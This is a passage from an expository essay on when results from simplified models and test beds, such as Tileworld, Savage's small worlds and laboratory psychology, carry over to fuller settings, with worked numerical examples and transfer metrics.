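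Nancy Cartwright spent years defending economists against the complaint that their assumptions are unrealistic. In *The vanity of rigour in economics* (2007), she compares that complaint to criticising Galileo for using a smooth plane. But she adds that the comparison also shows how misleading other unrealistic assumptions can be, and that economists may find those hard to avoid.

In *If no capacities then no credible worlds. But can models reveal capacities?*, Nancy Cartwright explains why it is difficult to study one attribute on its own in an economic model. Economics has few basic principles, so a modeller who wants an interesting conclusion has to add many assumptions about how the imagined economy is organised. The conclusion may then depend on those assumptions, in which case applying it to a real economy would mean generalising from a special case.

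It is also hard to study one attribute on its own in a test bed, because the others can't always be removed. An experimenter can bring friction close to zero and observe gravity acting almost alone, but the number of holes in Tileworld can't usefully be set to zero, because the robot would have nothing to do. The same goes for the size of the grid, the spread of scores among the holes and the time the robot needs to plan. A designer who wants to study commitment has to choose a value for each of these, and the size of its effect, or even the direction, may depend on those choices.

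A modeller can change the choices she made in building a model and see whether the result survives. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, argue that economists do this when they refine a model, and that it gives real support to a conclusion. Thomas Schelling's model of segregated cities can be tested this way. He moved coins around a checkerboard to show that households can end up segregated even if none of them wants segregation. A modeller can change the households' preferences or the shape of the board and see whether the coins still separate.

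This is a good reply to Cartwright when the modeller varies the assumption that matters, but it doesn't help with an assumption that every version shares. In twenty versions of Tileworld with different numbers of holes, the world is still a grid and the robot still always knows where the holes are.

The reply also assumes that one can judge simplifications separately. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes this as the standard view, on which a simplification is harmless if it distorts only something irrelevant. The paper argues that a model may instead distort its subject as a whole and still explain it, if both belong to a class of systems that behave alike despite their different details. Pollack's curve could then hold in a hospital even if nobody could isolate commitment there or in a grid. But someone would have to show that grids and hospitals belong to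 the same class, which seems no easier than showing that an attribute is separable.

### The additive fallacy

Moral philosophers run similar experiments in their heads. To find out whether a feature matters, they imagine two cases that differ only in that feature and compare their judgements of each.

In 1975, James Rachels compared two cases that differ only in whether a man kills or lets die. Smith will inherit a fortune if his young cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as Jones comes in, the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Rachels thought that Jones behaved no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

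Shelly Kagan rejected the inference in 1988. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he argued that it assumes that a feature which matters at all will make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that feature. That would follow if the moral status of an act were a "net balance or sum" of separate contributions, one from each feature. Kagan called this view the Additive Assumption, and relying on it without argument is the *additive fallacy*.

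The inference fails if features combine by multiplication. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a death counts for 10, that killing doubles the figure, and that the figure drops to zero if the person who dies was attacking the agent.

| | Innocent person | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20 | 0 |
| Letting die | 10 | 0 |
| Difference | 10 | 0 |

A philosopher who considered only attackers would conclude that killing is no worse than letting die, while one who considered only innocent people would conclude that it is twice as bad. Both would have held the other factors constant, but wrongly assumed that the values they chose for those factors made no difference.

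A difference between two cases can also be hard to see when their other features are extreme. Smith and Jones are both so wicked that readers may not notice a further difference between them. Similarly, the fastest setting of Pollack's grid hid any benefit of commitment.

Kagan's objection doesn't settle whether killing is worse than letting die. Rachels's example is still useful, because anyone who agrees with him about Smith and Jones has to give up the claim that killing is always worse. Results from small worlds can refute sweeping claims in the same way, such as that caution is always best.

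### The price of checking

Experimenters can look for interactions by changing several attributes together. If each of the nine attributes from the 1990 workshop has an easy and a hard level, testing every combination requires runs in 2⁹, or 512, different environments, compared with 10 when changing one attribute at a time.

The 512 runs can reveal every interaction, including those among the 36 pairs and 84 groups of three attributes, while the 10 runs can't reveal any because no run changes two attributes at once. The 512 runs also use the data better, because each attribute is at its easy level in 256 runs and at its hard level in the other 256, so every run helps to measure every effect.

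*Fractional designs* use a chosen part of the full set of combinations. Here is half of the full set for three features, sensor quality and the two from the example of the cautious and bold agents. Suppose sensor quality really makes no difference, so the scores are the same as before.

| Agent | Planning | Sensors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | Cheap | Good | 55 |
| Cautious | Cheap | Poor | 70 |
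| Bold | Costly | Poor | 50 |
| Cautious | Costly | Good | 40 |

In these four runs, good sensors appear to lower the average score by 12.5 points, from 60 to 47.5. This apparent effect comes entirely from the interaction between caution and planning cost, which was −25 and appears here at half its size. It arises even though each agent and each planning cost is tested once with good sensors and once with poor ones. The experimenter saved four runs by assuming that there was no such interaction, and she could not tell from the four scores that she was wrong.

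Larger fractions need weaker assumptions. For nine attributes with two levels each, the standard choices are these:

| Runs | What the experimenter can measure | What she has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| 10, one change at a time | Each attribute's effect at the baseline | No interactions, if the effects are to hold elsewhere |
| 16 | Each attribute's average effect | No interactions between pairs or larger groups |
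| 32 | Each average effect, even if pairs interact | No interactions among three or more |
| 128 | Each average effect and all 36 pairs | No interactions among four or more |
| 512 | Everything | Nothing about interactions |

In practice, "no interactions" means none large enough to matter. It is often reasonable to expect interactions among four or five attributes to be weak, but much less reasonable to expect this of interactions between pairs. An experimenter who can do 128 runs therefore learns most of what she needs with a quarter of the runs in the full design.

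Testing all 512 environments may be practical in simulation. An experimenter who repeated each one 51 times, as Pollack did with hers, would need 26,112 runs, a little over three times Pollack's total. It would be harder to provide a simulator that contains all nine attributes, which the early Tileworld did not.

Testing an attribute at only two levels is also sometimes not enough. Tests at only the slowest and fastest settings of Pollack's grid would have missed the advantage that commitment had at the settings in between.

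### A river in five squares

Few researchers have run the same experiments in both a small world and the larger one it came from. Barnes, Ghouri and Lewis did so with a task called River Crossing in *Explaining Evolutionary Agent-Based Models via Principled Simplification*, which extends work that Ghouri and colleagues published in 2020.

In the larger version, an agent on a 19-by-19 grid has to reach an object on the far side of a river. It must first pick up a stone and drop it in the water to make a bridge, but it gets no reward for making the bridge. A neural network controls the agent, and an evolutionary algorithm improves the network by making slightly altered copies and keeping those that score well.

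The small version is a strip of five squares, with water at the left end, a stone at the right end and the agent in the middle. A strategy is a number of steps to the right followed by a number of steps to the left. Only 12 strategies are possible, and the correct one is two steps right, then four left. Building the bridge earns 10 points, and walking into the water without the stone loses 10.

Barnes and colleagues first asked what happens if agents lose points for every step. In the small version, they could answer this by listing every score. With a penalty of one point per step, an agent that stands still scores 0, one that fetches the stone but stops just short of the water scores −5, and one that completes the solution scores 4. Agents therefore score worse as they get closer to the solution, until they reach it, so evolution favours agents that stay put. Without the penalty, selection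 does not push agents away from the solution. Barnes and colleagues ran each condition 100 times in both versions, for 100 generations on the strip and 10,000 on the grid.

| Runs that solved the task | Moving is free | Moving has a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strip, one agent at a time | 92% | 10% |
| Strip, population of five | 73% | 14% |
| Grid, one agent at a time | 31% | 10% |
| Grid, population of five | 26% | 8% |

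The cost lowered success on both the strip and the grid, and the same explanation applied to both, but the size of the effect did not transfer. With one agent at a time, the cost lowered success by 82 percentage points on the strip and by 21 on the grid.

Barnes and colleagues also count the effect of population size as a successful prediction, since the larger population did worse in both versions when moving was free. The evidence for this is weaker. On the grid the difference was only 5 points, which could easily be chance in 100 runs. They also changed the rule for replacing agents when they enlarged the population, and they suspect the new rule caused the drop on the strip, so the comparison doesn't isolate population size.

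In a third experiment, a method that worked on the strip clearly failed to transfer to the grid. Biologically minded programmers sometimes add *random immigrants*, new agents with random strategies, to stop a population from getting stuck. On the strip, replacing a tenth of the offspring with immigrants raised success from 73% to 100% when moving was free, and from 14% to 64% when moving had a cost. Replacing a fifth raised success to 84% when moving had a cost. On the grid, immigrants made no consistent difference. Whatever the proportion of immigrants, success stayed between 19% and 35% when moving was free and between 5% and 14% when it had a cost.

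Chance accounts for most of the success on the strip. If a random newcomer is equally likely to have any of the 12 strategies, ten newcomers have about a 58% chance of including the right one, and twenty have about an 82% chance. Roughly that many arrive in 100 generations when newcomers replace a tenth or a fifth of the offspring. A random neural network's chance of solving the grid is far below one in twelve.

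Barnes and colleagues conclude that a prediction can survive simplification if it depends on a feature the simplification preserves, such as the penalty for approaching the solution, but can fail if it depends on a quantity the simplification has reduced, such as the number of possible strategies. They recommend checking whether the simplification has altered each feature. The advice is sensible, but three experiments on one task give it limited support, and Barnes and colleagues do not claim to have proved it. The larger version of the task is also simplified, since it lacks the traps and spare stones of the original.

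The task's inventors did not say in their 2007 paper what an agent does when it has no goal, and Barnes and colleagues found an interaction here too. They had such an agent stand still. If it wandered at random instead, every agent would move at every step and lose the same amount for moving, so staying still would bring no advantage and the penalty for approaching the solution would disappear. The deduction for moving matters only if agents can stay still. Someone listing the task's attributes in advance would probably not have thought to include what agents do without a goal, and testing every combination on the list would then have missed the interaction. Barnes and colleagues think it would have been hard to understand without the strip, where the scores of all twelve strategies fit in one small table.

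## Whether the best choice in a simplified decision problem stays best

Barnes and colleagues had both the five-square strip and the larger grid, so they could compare them. Someone deciding whether to buy a car or change jobs has only a simplified version of the decision, because nobody can list everything that might follow. She picks the best option in that version and hopes it would also be best in the full one.

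In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972; first published 1954) describes a man, Jones, who can buy either a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats this as a choice among three certain *consequences*. But the convertible is fragile, and Jones will be glad of it only if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm. If someone in his family falls ill, he will wish he had kept the money, and if prices rise steeply, he will wish he had spent it. Each consequence is therefore a gamble.

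Jones's description is a small world in Savage's sense. In the *grand world*, each possible state specifies everything that could affect how Jones's life turns out. Jones gets the small world from the grand one by grouping many states together and treating gambles, such as owning the convertible, as if they were prizes.

A test bed such as Tileworld is a different kind of small world, because anything its designers leave out, such as illness, doesn't happen there. Jones's relatives can still fall ill even if he leaves them out of his description. He therefore needs his ranking of the options to hold when he describes the same environment more fully, whereas Hanks's extensibility argument is about moving a result from one environment to another.

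In *Making decisions in large worlds*, the economist Ken Binmore recalls two proverbs that Savage used to explain the distinction. Under "Look before you leap", Jones thinks through everything that might happen before he chooses. Under "Cross that bridge when you come to it", he leaves some of it until later. Savage thought there was truth in both. Taken to its extreme, the first proverb would require Jones to decide once, in full detail, how to live the rest of his life. Savage admitted that this single grand decision was highly unrealistic and said he discussed it "tongue in cheek", but he needed it to explain what makes a small world satisfactory. He told casual readers they could skip the section. In *サヴェジ基礎論における術語Worldについて(9)*, a Japanese commentary that quotes the section paragraph by paragraph, 園 (2000) considers it indispensable for understanding Savage's attitude to uncertainty.

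### When both descriptions give the same answer

In the standard theory, a person gives each outcome a *utility*, a number for how much she values it. For each option, she multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results to get the option's *expected utility*. She then picks the option with the highest expected utility. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) explain in *Risk writ large* that this method picks the same option whether outcomes are described coarsely or finely, if the utility of each coarse outcome is the weighted average of the utilities of the finer outcomes it contains.

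The proof takes two lines. Suppose coarse outcome *i* has probability `p_i` and contains finer outcomes *j* with probabilities `p_ij` and utilities `u_ij`. Its correct value is

`v_i = Σj p_ij u_ij / p_i`

Multiplying by `p_i` and adding over all the coarse outcomes gives

`Σi p_i v_i = Σi Σj p_ij u_ij`

The left side is the option's expected utility in the coarse description, and the right side is its expected utility in the fine one. They are equal for every option, so the options rank the same in both descriptions.

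People often use a typical value where the theory requires an average. A market trader can rent an indoor stall, which earns 10 for certain, or an outdoor stall, which usually earns 12. (Treat the earnings as utilities.) She writes down "indoors 10, outdoors 12" and goes outdoors. But one day in ten a storm ruins her stock and she loses 20, so the outdoor stall's average is

`0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−20) = 8.8`

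The indoor stall is better. Her error of 3.2 was larger than the 2 points that separated the options in her description. If storms came only one day in twenty, the outdoor average would be 10.4, and her choice would have been right even though her figure was wrong. The ranking reverses once storms are more frequent than one day in sixteen.

The trader can find the correct average without listing every possible mishap, because her average takings over hundreds of days include losses from causes she never thought of. This works badly for rare disasters. If a disaster happens one day in a thousand, there is about a 90% chance that a hundred days of records won't include one.

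### A theory that depends on the level of detail

Some philosophers think expected utility leaves too little room for caution. Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted* theory starts with an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. If the weight is the probability of doing at least that well, the total is the expected utility. Buchak's main example uses the square of that probability, so unlikely improvements count for less.

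Thoma and Weisberg apply this to a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2. Its risk-weighted value is

`0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9`

Now merge the outcomes 0 and 1 into a single coarse outcome. It contains an even chance of each, which is worth (1/2)², or 1/4, by the same method. The gamble is then worth

`1/4 + (1/3)² × (2 − 1/4) = 4/9`

Someone offered a certain 1/2 instead would take the gamble under the fine description and refuse it under the coarse one. The expected utility is 1 in both.

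Buchak accepts that her theory applies only to final outcomes, described in enough detail to include everything the person cares about. Thoma and Weisberg argue that this restriction undermines one of the main reasons for adopting the theory, its handling of a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer gamble A in the table below to gamble B, and many of them also prefer C to D. Expected utility rules out this combination because moving from A to B makes the same change as moving from D to C, replacing an 11% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The risk-weighted theory allows it, at least when people care only about the prizes.

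| Gamble | Value, prizes only | Value, with the rest of life included |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 | 0.887 |
| B: 1% nothing, 89% $1 million, 10% $5 million | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| C: 90% nothing, 10% $5 million | 0.02 | −0.073 |
| D: 89% nothing, 11% $1 million | 0.0121 | −0.079 |

The first column of values uses utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes. For the second, Thoma and Weisberg added a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each prize's utility to represent the ordinary uncertainty of life. A millionaire can still fall ill or lose a lawsuit, so the utility of A is no longer certain, and B now ranks above A.

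With a standard deviation of 0.1 and slightly more aversion to risk, the usual preferences return. But this requires a person to be almost certain that life with the million would turn out better than she now expects life without it to be, which Thoma and Weisberg consider implausible. They also tried assuming that wealth protects people from misfortune, but only very specific combinations of figures produced these preferences. They tested only weights that are powers of the probability, and they accept that other weights might do better.

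A defender of the theory could reply that each person decides where to stop adding detail, so anyone who treats the million as certain may prefer it. Thoma and Weisberg answer that the theory's advice would then depend on how a person happened to frame the choice, and that she would probably care about the omitted details on other occasions. This is a serious problem for the reply, though it doesn't show that preferring the certain million is unreasonable.

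### Right choices and wrong probabilities

Savage hoped to do more than rank options. He gave seven axioms for consistent choice and showed that anyone who obeys them chooses as if she had a probability for each state and a utility for each consequence. An observer could then infer her beliefs from her choices.

Savage used the term *pseudo-microcosm* for a small world in which a person's choices obey the axioms. Such a world is a true *microcosm* if the probabilities and utilities inferred from her choices also match those of the grand world. The utilities always match, which Savage found "somewhat surprising", but the probabilities may not.

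Suppose Jones thinks the Red and Blue parties are equally likely to win an election, and a bookmaker offers him bets that pay in pesos. A peso will be worth one dollar if Red wins and three dollars if Blue wins.

| | Red wins | Blue wins |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Value of a peso | 1 | 3 |
| Probability × value | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Share of the total, which his choices reveal | 1/4 | 3/4 |

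Jones will be indifferent between 300 pesos if Red wins and 100 pesos if Blue wins. An observer who counts only pesos will conclude that he thinks Blue three times as likely to win. Nothing in his betting will contradict this, because he ranks every peso bet exactly as someone with probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 would. (The axioms also require the states to be finely divisible, which Jones can arrange by adding coin tosses to the description.)

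In Savage's general formula, the revealed probability of an event *B* is

`Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)`

`P(B)` is the person's real probability of *B*, and *g* and *h* are two prizes; she prefers *h* to *g*. `E(h − g)` is how much more *h* is worth than *g* on average, and `E(h − g | B)` is the same average when *B* happens. If *g* is nothing and *h* is one peso, the formula gives ½ × 3 ÷ 2, or 3/4, for a Blue victory.

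Jones's peso bets are all correct, so the false probabilities do no harm until someone uses them for something else. Suppose a friend offers him a $70 ticket that pays $100 if Blue wins, and a dollar is worth the same to him whoever wins. If he trusts the probability of 3/4, he will value the ticket at $75 and buy it, although it is worth only $50 at his real probability of 1/2.

A pseudo-microcosm is a microcosm if it has at least one pair of prizes, one worth more than the other, whose difference in value is the same on average whichever small-world event happens. Dollar prizes meet this condition, but peso prizes don't. To check it, Jones has to know what each prize would be worth in every part of the grand world, which the small world was meant to make unnecessary. Savage complained that checking the condition seems to require "taking the grand world much too seriously".

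He thought some cases were safe, such as drawing a numbered ticket from a drum, where the number affects an ordinary person's life only through the prizes. He considered the chance of being misled in practice "remote", but the lack of a usable test "ground for caution". The caution seems better founded than the reassurance. Lottery numbers don't affect what money is worth, but many of the things people bet on or insure against do, including inflation, illness and unemployment.

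### What the decision maker leaves out

In Jones's case, the value of the prizes depends on something he has already listed. A person may also overlook whole events and options. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask when the best choice among the options a person has considered would still be part of the best overall plan.

One of their examples is a decision about flood insurance for a house in Houston. Say the policy costs 10 and pays 50 if a hurricane floods the house, which has a one in ten chance of happening. The owner gains 40 if there is a flood and loses 10 if there isn't, for an average of −5, so she declines. She hasn't considered her job, and money would be worth three times as much to her if she lost it. How this affects the decision depends on when she would lose it:

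| When she would lose her job | Average value of the policy | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −5 | Decline |
| One time in ten, whatever the weather | −6 | Decline |
| Whenever a hurricane floods the house | +3 | Buy |

In the second row, the risk to her job multiplies the policy's gains and losses by the same average amount, so the sign stays the same. In the third, it increases only the gain.

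Grant and Quiggin prove that two conditions together are sufficient for the small-world choice to remain best. The first concerns how the considered and unconsidered parts of life combine. If their utilities are *r* and *s*, the total must have the form

`r + s + k × r × s`

where *k* is a constant small enough that neither part can reverse the other's ranking. The second condition is that the events she has considered are independent of those she hasn't. If *k* is zero, she needs only the first condition, because what she overlooked adds the same amount to every option she considered. When *k* isn't zero, the formula can be rewritten as a product, and independence allows her to maximise each factor separately.

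The first condition can hold in fairly ordinary cases. Grant and Quiggin show that it holds for someone whose gains and losses are sums of money that add together, and whose attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on her wealth. But independence is hard to check, because the homeowner can't ask whether a hurricane would affect something she has never thought of.

Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, separates three kinds of uncertainty that don't fit Savage's small worlds. Under *ambiguity*, a person can't settle on a single probability for each event, as when the homeowner has no idea how often hurricanes will come as the climate changes. Under *option uncertainty*, she can't say what an option would lead to even if she knew the state of the world, perhaps because she doesn't know whether the insurer would accept her claim. Under *state space uncertainty*, her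 list of possible states is incomplete. Averaging over finer outcomes solves none of these problems, because it assumes she already knows the outcomes and their probabilities.

### Choosing in a large world

Binmore concludes that the theory is valid only in small worlds, by which he means those where a person can always consider what might happen before she acts. He argues that Savage's axioms require only that her judgements be consistent with one another. To make them consistent, she has to consider beforehand what she would believe after every piece of news she might receive, and adjust her opinions until they agree. If something happens that she never considered, she has no good reason to keep following her plan.

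This limit is sensible but stricter than it sounds. Jones's description of his choice is small in Savage's sense because it has only three consequences, but it isn't small in Binmore's sense because Jones can't foresee everything that would change the value of those consequences. Later work often uses *small* in the stricter sense. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017), for example, uses "small world" to mean one whose structure the learner fully knows. Few decisions outside casinos and board games would meet that condition.

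Binmore may also be wrong about Savage's intentions. Savage wrote that the grand decision had "in principle" guided his whole argument, and he judged small worlds by how well they agreed with it. Binmore describes the second half of the book as an attempt to develop different ideas for large worlds, but Savage, in his preface to the 1972 edition, described it as a failed attempt to justify standard statistical methods from his own point of view.

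If Binmore is right about the limit, people need some other way to choose in large worlds. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?*, contrast two engineering problems. A manufacturer who wants to pack 12 ounces of soup in as little tin as possible can use geometry to find the best design and be sure that no other uses less. An aircraft manufacturer designing a flight control system can't be sure that no other design would work better, because the operating conditions are too complex and uncertain. Brighton and Gigerenzer use the name "Savage's problem" for the dangers of applying methods made for the first kind of problem to the second.

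The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules often do better in large worlds because they leave less to estimate. Suppose a shopkeeper could forecast Tuesday's sales from her average for all days, which is 100, or from her average for past Tuesdays. The true Tuesday average is 102, and Tuesday sales vary with a standard deviation of 10. If she uses the all-days average, her estimate of the Tuesday average is off by 2, for a squared error of 4. If she averages ten past Tuesdays, the expected squared error is 10² ÷ 10, or 10. The all-days average is better until she has more than 25 Tuesdays to learn from.

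A supporter of expected utility could point out that the shopkeeper would do better still by combining the two estimates. Giving the Tuesday average a weight of two-sevenths would reduce the expected squared error to about 2.9. But to choose that weight, she has to know how much Tuesdays differ from other days, which is what she was trying to find out. The disagreement is about how much people can reasonably claim to know before they choose. In a large world, they may know too little to calculate the best weight or to be sure that the simple rule is better.

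Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, makes a related objection to another rival, Conviction Narrative Theory. On this theory, people facing deep uncertainty choose by constructing stories about how things will turn out. Greco accuses its supporters of a double standard, faulting probabilistic theories for failing on grand-world problems while praising their own theory for how it handles small-world ones. He argues that the comparison is less clear when both are judged by the same standard.

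His point also applies to simple rules. Both the shopkeeper's rule and the more elaborate forecast could fail if a new road took her customers away. But a rule that depends on fewer estimates may lose less when the description turns out to be wrong. Finding out whether it does requires comparing the methods on particular problems.

In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) also favours judging case by case. He describes an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy between a person's decision and that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy may not be convincing, and sometimes a different argument is better. The analogy suits the market trader well if she has years of records and storms are her main worry. It is misleading about Jones's beliefs when he bets in pesos, because a gambler's chips, unlike his pesos, are worth the same whichever number comes up. Jones can correct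 this by betting in dollars, but the homeowner who has never thought about her job doesn't know that her analysis needs correcting.

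## How transfer can be tested

Researchers can usually compare a simplified problem with a fuller version of it, because they built the simplified environment and can make it more realistic. They can often also get at least a little evidence from the target environment. If they can't, they can look at how well similar results have transferred, or practise on a simulated society whose workings somebody else knows.

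### Relaxing one assumption at a time

Pollack's richer grid was a first step towards relaxing Hanks's list of assumptions gradually. The full method has five steps:

1. List the statements that are true of the small world and false of the target.
2. Decide what would count as the result breaking.
3. Choose one assumption, and write down how dropping it should change the result and why.
4. Drop it, leave everything else alone and repeat the experiment.
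5. If the prediction was right, keep the change and go on to the next assumption. If it was wrong, find out why first.

Suppose a committed robot beats a cautious one by 15 points on a bare grid. The experimenter thinks this is because the cautious robot wastes time reconsidering, and she decides that the finding will have broken if the advantage falls below 5 points. Her (invented) record might look like this:

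| Assumption dropped | Prediction | Committed robot's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 15 |
| Moving costs nothing | No change, since both robots travel about as far | 14 |
| Thinking is quick | A rise, since reconsidering now takes longer | 21 |
| The robot always knows where the holes are | A slight fall, since a committed robot is slower to notice a mistake | −4 |

The finding no longer holds when the robots lack perfect information. The experimenter predicted the direction of the change but badly misjudged its size, so her explanation is incomplete. Perhaps the committed robot keeps walking all the way to holes that closed long ago.

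Imperfect information may not be the only cause, because both robots were also thinking slowly by then. To check, she can return to the bare grid and drop only the assumption of perfect information. If the committed robot still wins there, the trouble comes from an interaction with one of the earlier changes. Her sequence covered four of the eight possible combinations of the three assumptions, and a different order would have covered different intermediate combinations.

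She writes her predictions down beforehand because people can explain almost any result afterwards, as Pollack explained her curve. Someone guessing "up" or "down" at random would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five predictions right. Five correct predictions are therefore some evidence for the explanation as well as for the finding.

An experimenter can also relax an assumption too far. *Towards a methodology for describing the relationship between simulation and reality* (Schneider, Sklar and colleagues) describes a 1995 experiment in which Jakobi and colleagues developed robot controllers in simulations with no random error, with the amount they had measured in the real world, and with much more. Only the controllers developed with the measured amount worked on a real robot.

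This method can identify the assumption at which a result fails, but only if that assumption is on the list. Even the most realistic version of the grid is a simulation, so a result that holds at every step has still not been tested in the target environment.

### Running the same solutions in both places

Schneider and colleagues propose testing transfer by running the same methods in simulation and in reality and comparing the results in several ways. They want to make precise the common claim among simulator users that whatever works in simulation will work in reality "to some degree". In one case study, they compared four ways of dividing the work among three robots that had to visit eight places. They ran each method 6 times physically and 30 times in simulation in each of six scenarios, for a total of 144 physical and 720 simulated runs.

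Here are invented results for five methods of delivering parcels. The scores are percentages of successful deliveries.

| Method | Small-world score | Target score | Small-world rank | Target rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 62 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 85 | 64 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 60 | 30 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 50 | 42 | 5 | 4 |

*Linear correlation* measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. If *x* is a method's score in the small world, *y* is its score in the target, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages, the formula is

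`r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)`

The result is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and around 0 if there is no such pattern. Here it is 812 ÷ √(1,120 × 803.2), or about 0.86.

*Rank correlation* uses only the order. If *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks, *n* is the number of methods and there are no ties, then

`ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))`

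Four of the methods move by one place, so Σd² is 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

Five methods are too few to rule out chance as the explanation for this high rank correlation. They can finish in 120 orders. Eight of these match the small-world order at least as closely as the observed order does: the same order, four orders with one neighbouring pair swapped, and three with two such pairs swapped. Another eight disagree just as strongly. If the small world had no bearing on the target, a rank correlation at least this far from zero would therefore occur 16 times in 120, an exact two-sided *p* of about 0.13. With five methods, only a perfect match or reversal would pass the usual 5% threshold. With ten, a rank correlation of 0.8 would have a *p* below 0.01.

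Rank correlation treats both swaps alike, although A and B are only 2 points apart in the target and D and E are 12 apart. *Mean maximum rank violation* takes this into account. For each method, the researcher finds every other method that the small world put on the wrong side of it, and notes the largest gap between their target scores. She then averages these gaps over all the methods:

`(2 + 2 + 0 + 12 + 12) / 5 = 5.6 points`

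A value of zero means that the small world put every pair in the right order.

Someone who only wants to pick the best method may not care about any of these figures. If she picks A because it won in the small world, her success rate will be 2 points lower than with B. Most of the 5.6 comes from D and E, which she would never have chosen. Even the reversed ranking of A and B may be due to chance, since an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 62% and 64% would require about 9,000 deliveries with each method.

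All three measures also leave out the overall drop in performance, from an average score of 71 in the small world to about 50 in the target. If every target score fell by another 20 points, the correlations and the mean maximum rank violation would stay the same. The measures suit claims about which method is better, but a claim that a controller will work as well as it did in simulation requires comparing the scores themselves.

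Schneider and colleagues also compare ranges. Suppose simulated deliveries mostly take between 8 and 14 minutes. A manager can plan with that range if real deliveries mostly take between 9 and 12 minutes, but not if they take between 6 and 20, even if the averages are the same. If the ranges extend one standard deviation either side of the average, about a third of deliveries will normally fall outside them, so she still can't be sure that any particular delivery will fall within the range.

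### How earlier laboratory results fared

A researcher who can't test a new result in the target environment can check how often similar results have transferred. Psychologists are unusually well placed to do this because they have studied many questions both inside and outside the laboratory.

In 1999, Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman collected 38 pairs of results from 21 *meta-analyses*, studies that combine the results of many earlier ones. Each pair gave the average size of an effect in the laboratory and in the field. The correlation between the two was 0.73, and the researchers concluded that psychologists had been discovering "truth, not triviality" in the laboratory.

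With a correlation like this, some laboratory and field results can still differ widely. In the same data, watching violent media had about twice as large an effect on aggression in the laboratory as in the field (0.87 standard deviations against 0.42). Ingratiation, such as flattery, improved people's evaluations by 0.38 standard deviations in university studies but worsened them by 0.07 in the field.

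Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the comparison with 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses. He expressed each effect as a correlation between cause and outcome, and called correlations of 0.20 or less small and those above 0.40 large. In the table below, industrial-organisational psychology is the study of people at work.

| Laboratory effects | Pairs | Correlation with field effects | Share that changed sign |
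|---|---|---|---|
| All | 216 | 0.71 | 14% |
| Industrial-organisational psychology | 72 | 0.89 | 3% |
| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 | 26% |
| Small | 112 | 0.47 | 23% |
| Medium | 66 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Large | 38 | 0.83 | 3% |

The overall correlation is close to the earlier one, but it depends heavily on industrial-organisational psychology and falls to 0.55 without that subfield. Mitchell also left out one extreme pair, which compared imaginary and real groups on how the distance between people affects whether others will pass between them. Including it lowers the overall correlation to 0.64 and the social psychology correlation from 0.53 to 0.29. Because one pair in 81 can make that much difference, the figure for social psychology is only a rough guide.

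The average effect was 0.17 in both the laboratory and the field, so laboratory effects were not generally larger. But the difference between a laboratory effect and its field counterpart had a standard deviation of 0.18, about as large as the average effect.

Fradera (2012) points out in *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?* that the subfields differ partly because social psychologists studied more small effects, which can change sign more easily. If the true effect is 0.05 in both settings and the field estimate comes from 400 people, chance alone would make that estimate negative about 16% of the time. Some of the sign changes that Mitchell counted may therefore be due to chance rather than to the change of setting.

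Differences in effect size can't be the whole explanation if the estimates are roughly right, because the subfields also differ when the effects are of similar size. For medium effects, the correlation was 0.84 in industrial-organisational psychology and 0.57 in social psychology. Mitchell suggests, but did not test, that psychologists who study work have traditionally distrusted laboratory results and may therefore take more care to make their experiments realistic.

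Topics within a subfield vary too. Laboratory studies by industrial-organisational psychologists generally predicted field results better than those by social psychologists, but for leadership the order was reversed, based on only 17 pairs. Developmental psychology did worst, with field results that tended to go in the opposite direction from the laboratory results, but Jarrett (2012), in *Do psychology findings replicate outside the lab?*, cautions against reading much into three comparisons.

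These figures are most useful as a starting estimate. An employer who reads about a large effect in a laboratory study of work has good reason to expect an effect in the same direction at her own firm. A charity that reads about a small effect should seriously consider that its programme may have the opposite of the intended effect. Neither can tell from the correlation how large the effect will be, and Mitchell warns that even a high correlation may not justify an expensive programme.

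The figures also don't show why a result changed. Laboratory and field studies may differ in their participants, tasks and decade, and pairing them doesn't separate these causes. A change also isn't always a failure. Mitchell cites the psychologist Douglas Mook, who pointed out in 1983 that researchers run some experiments to test a theory or find out what is possible, without claiming that the result is typical of everyday life.

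### Simulated societies with known causes

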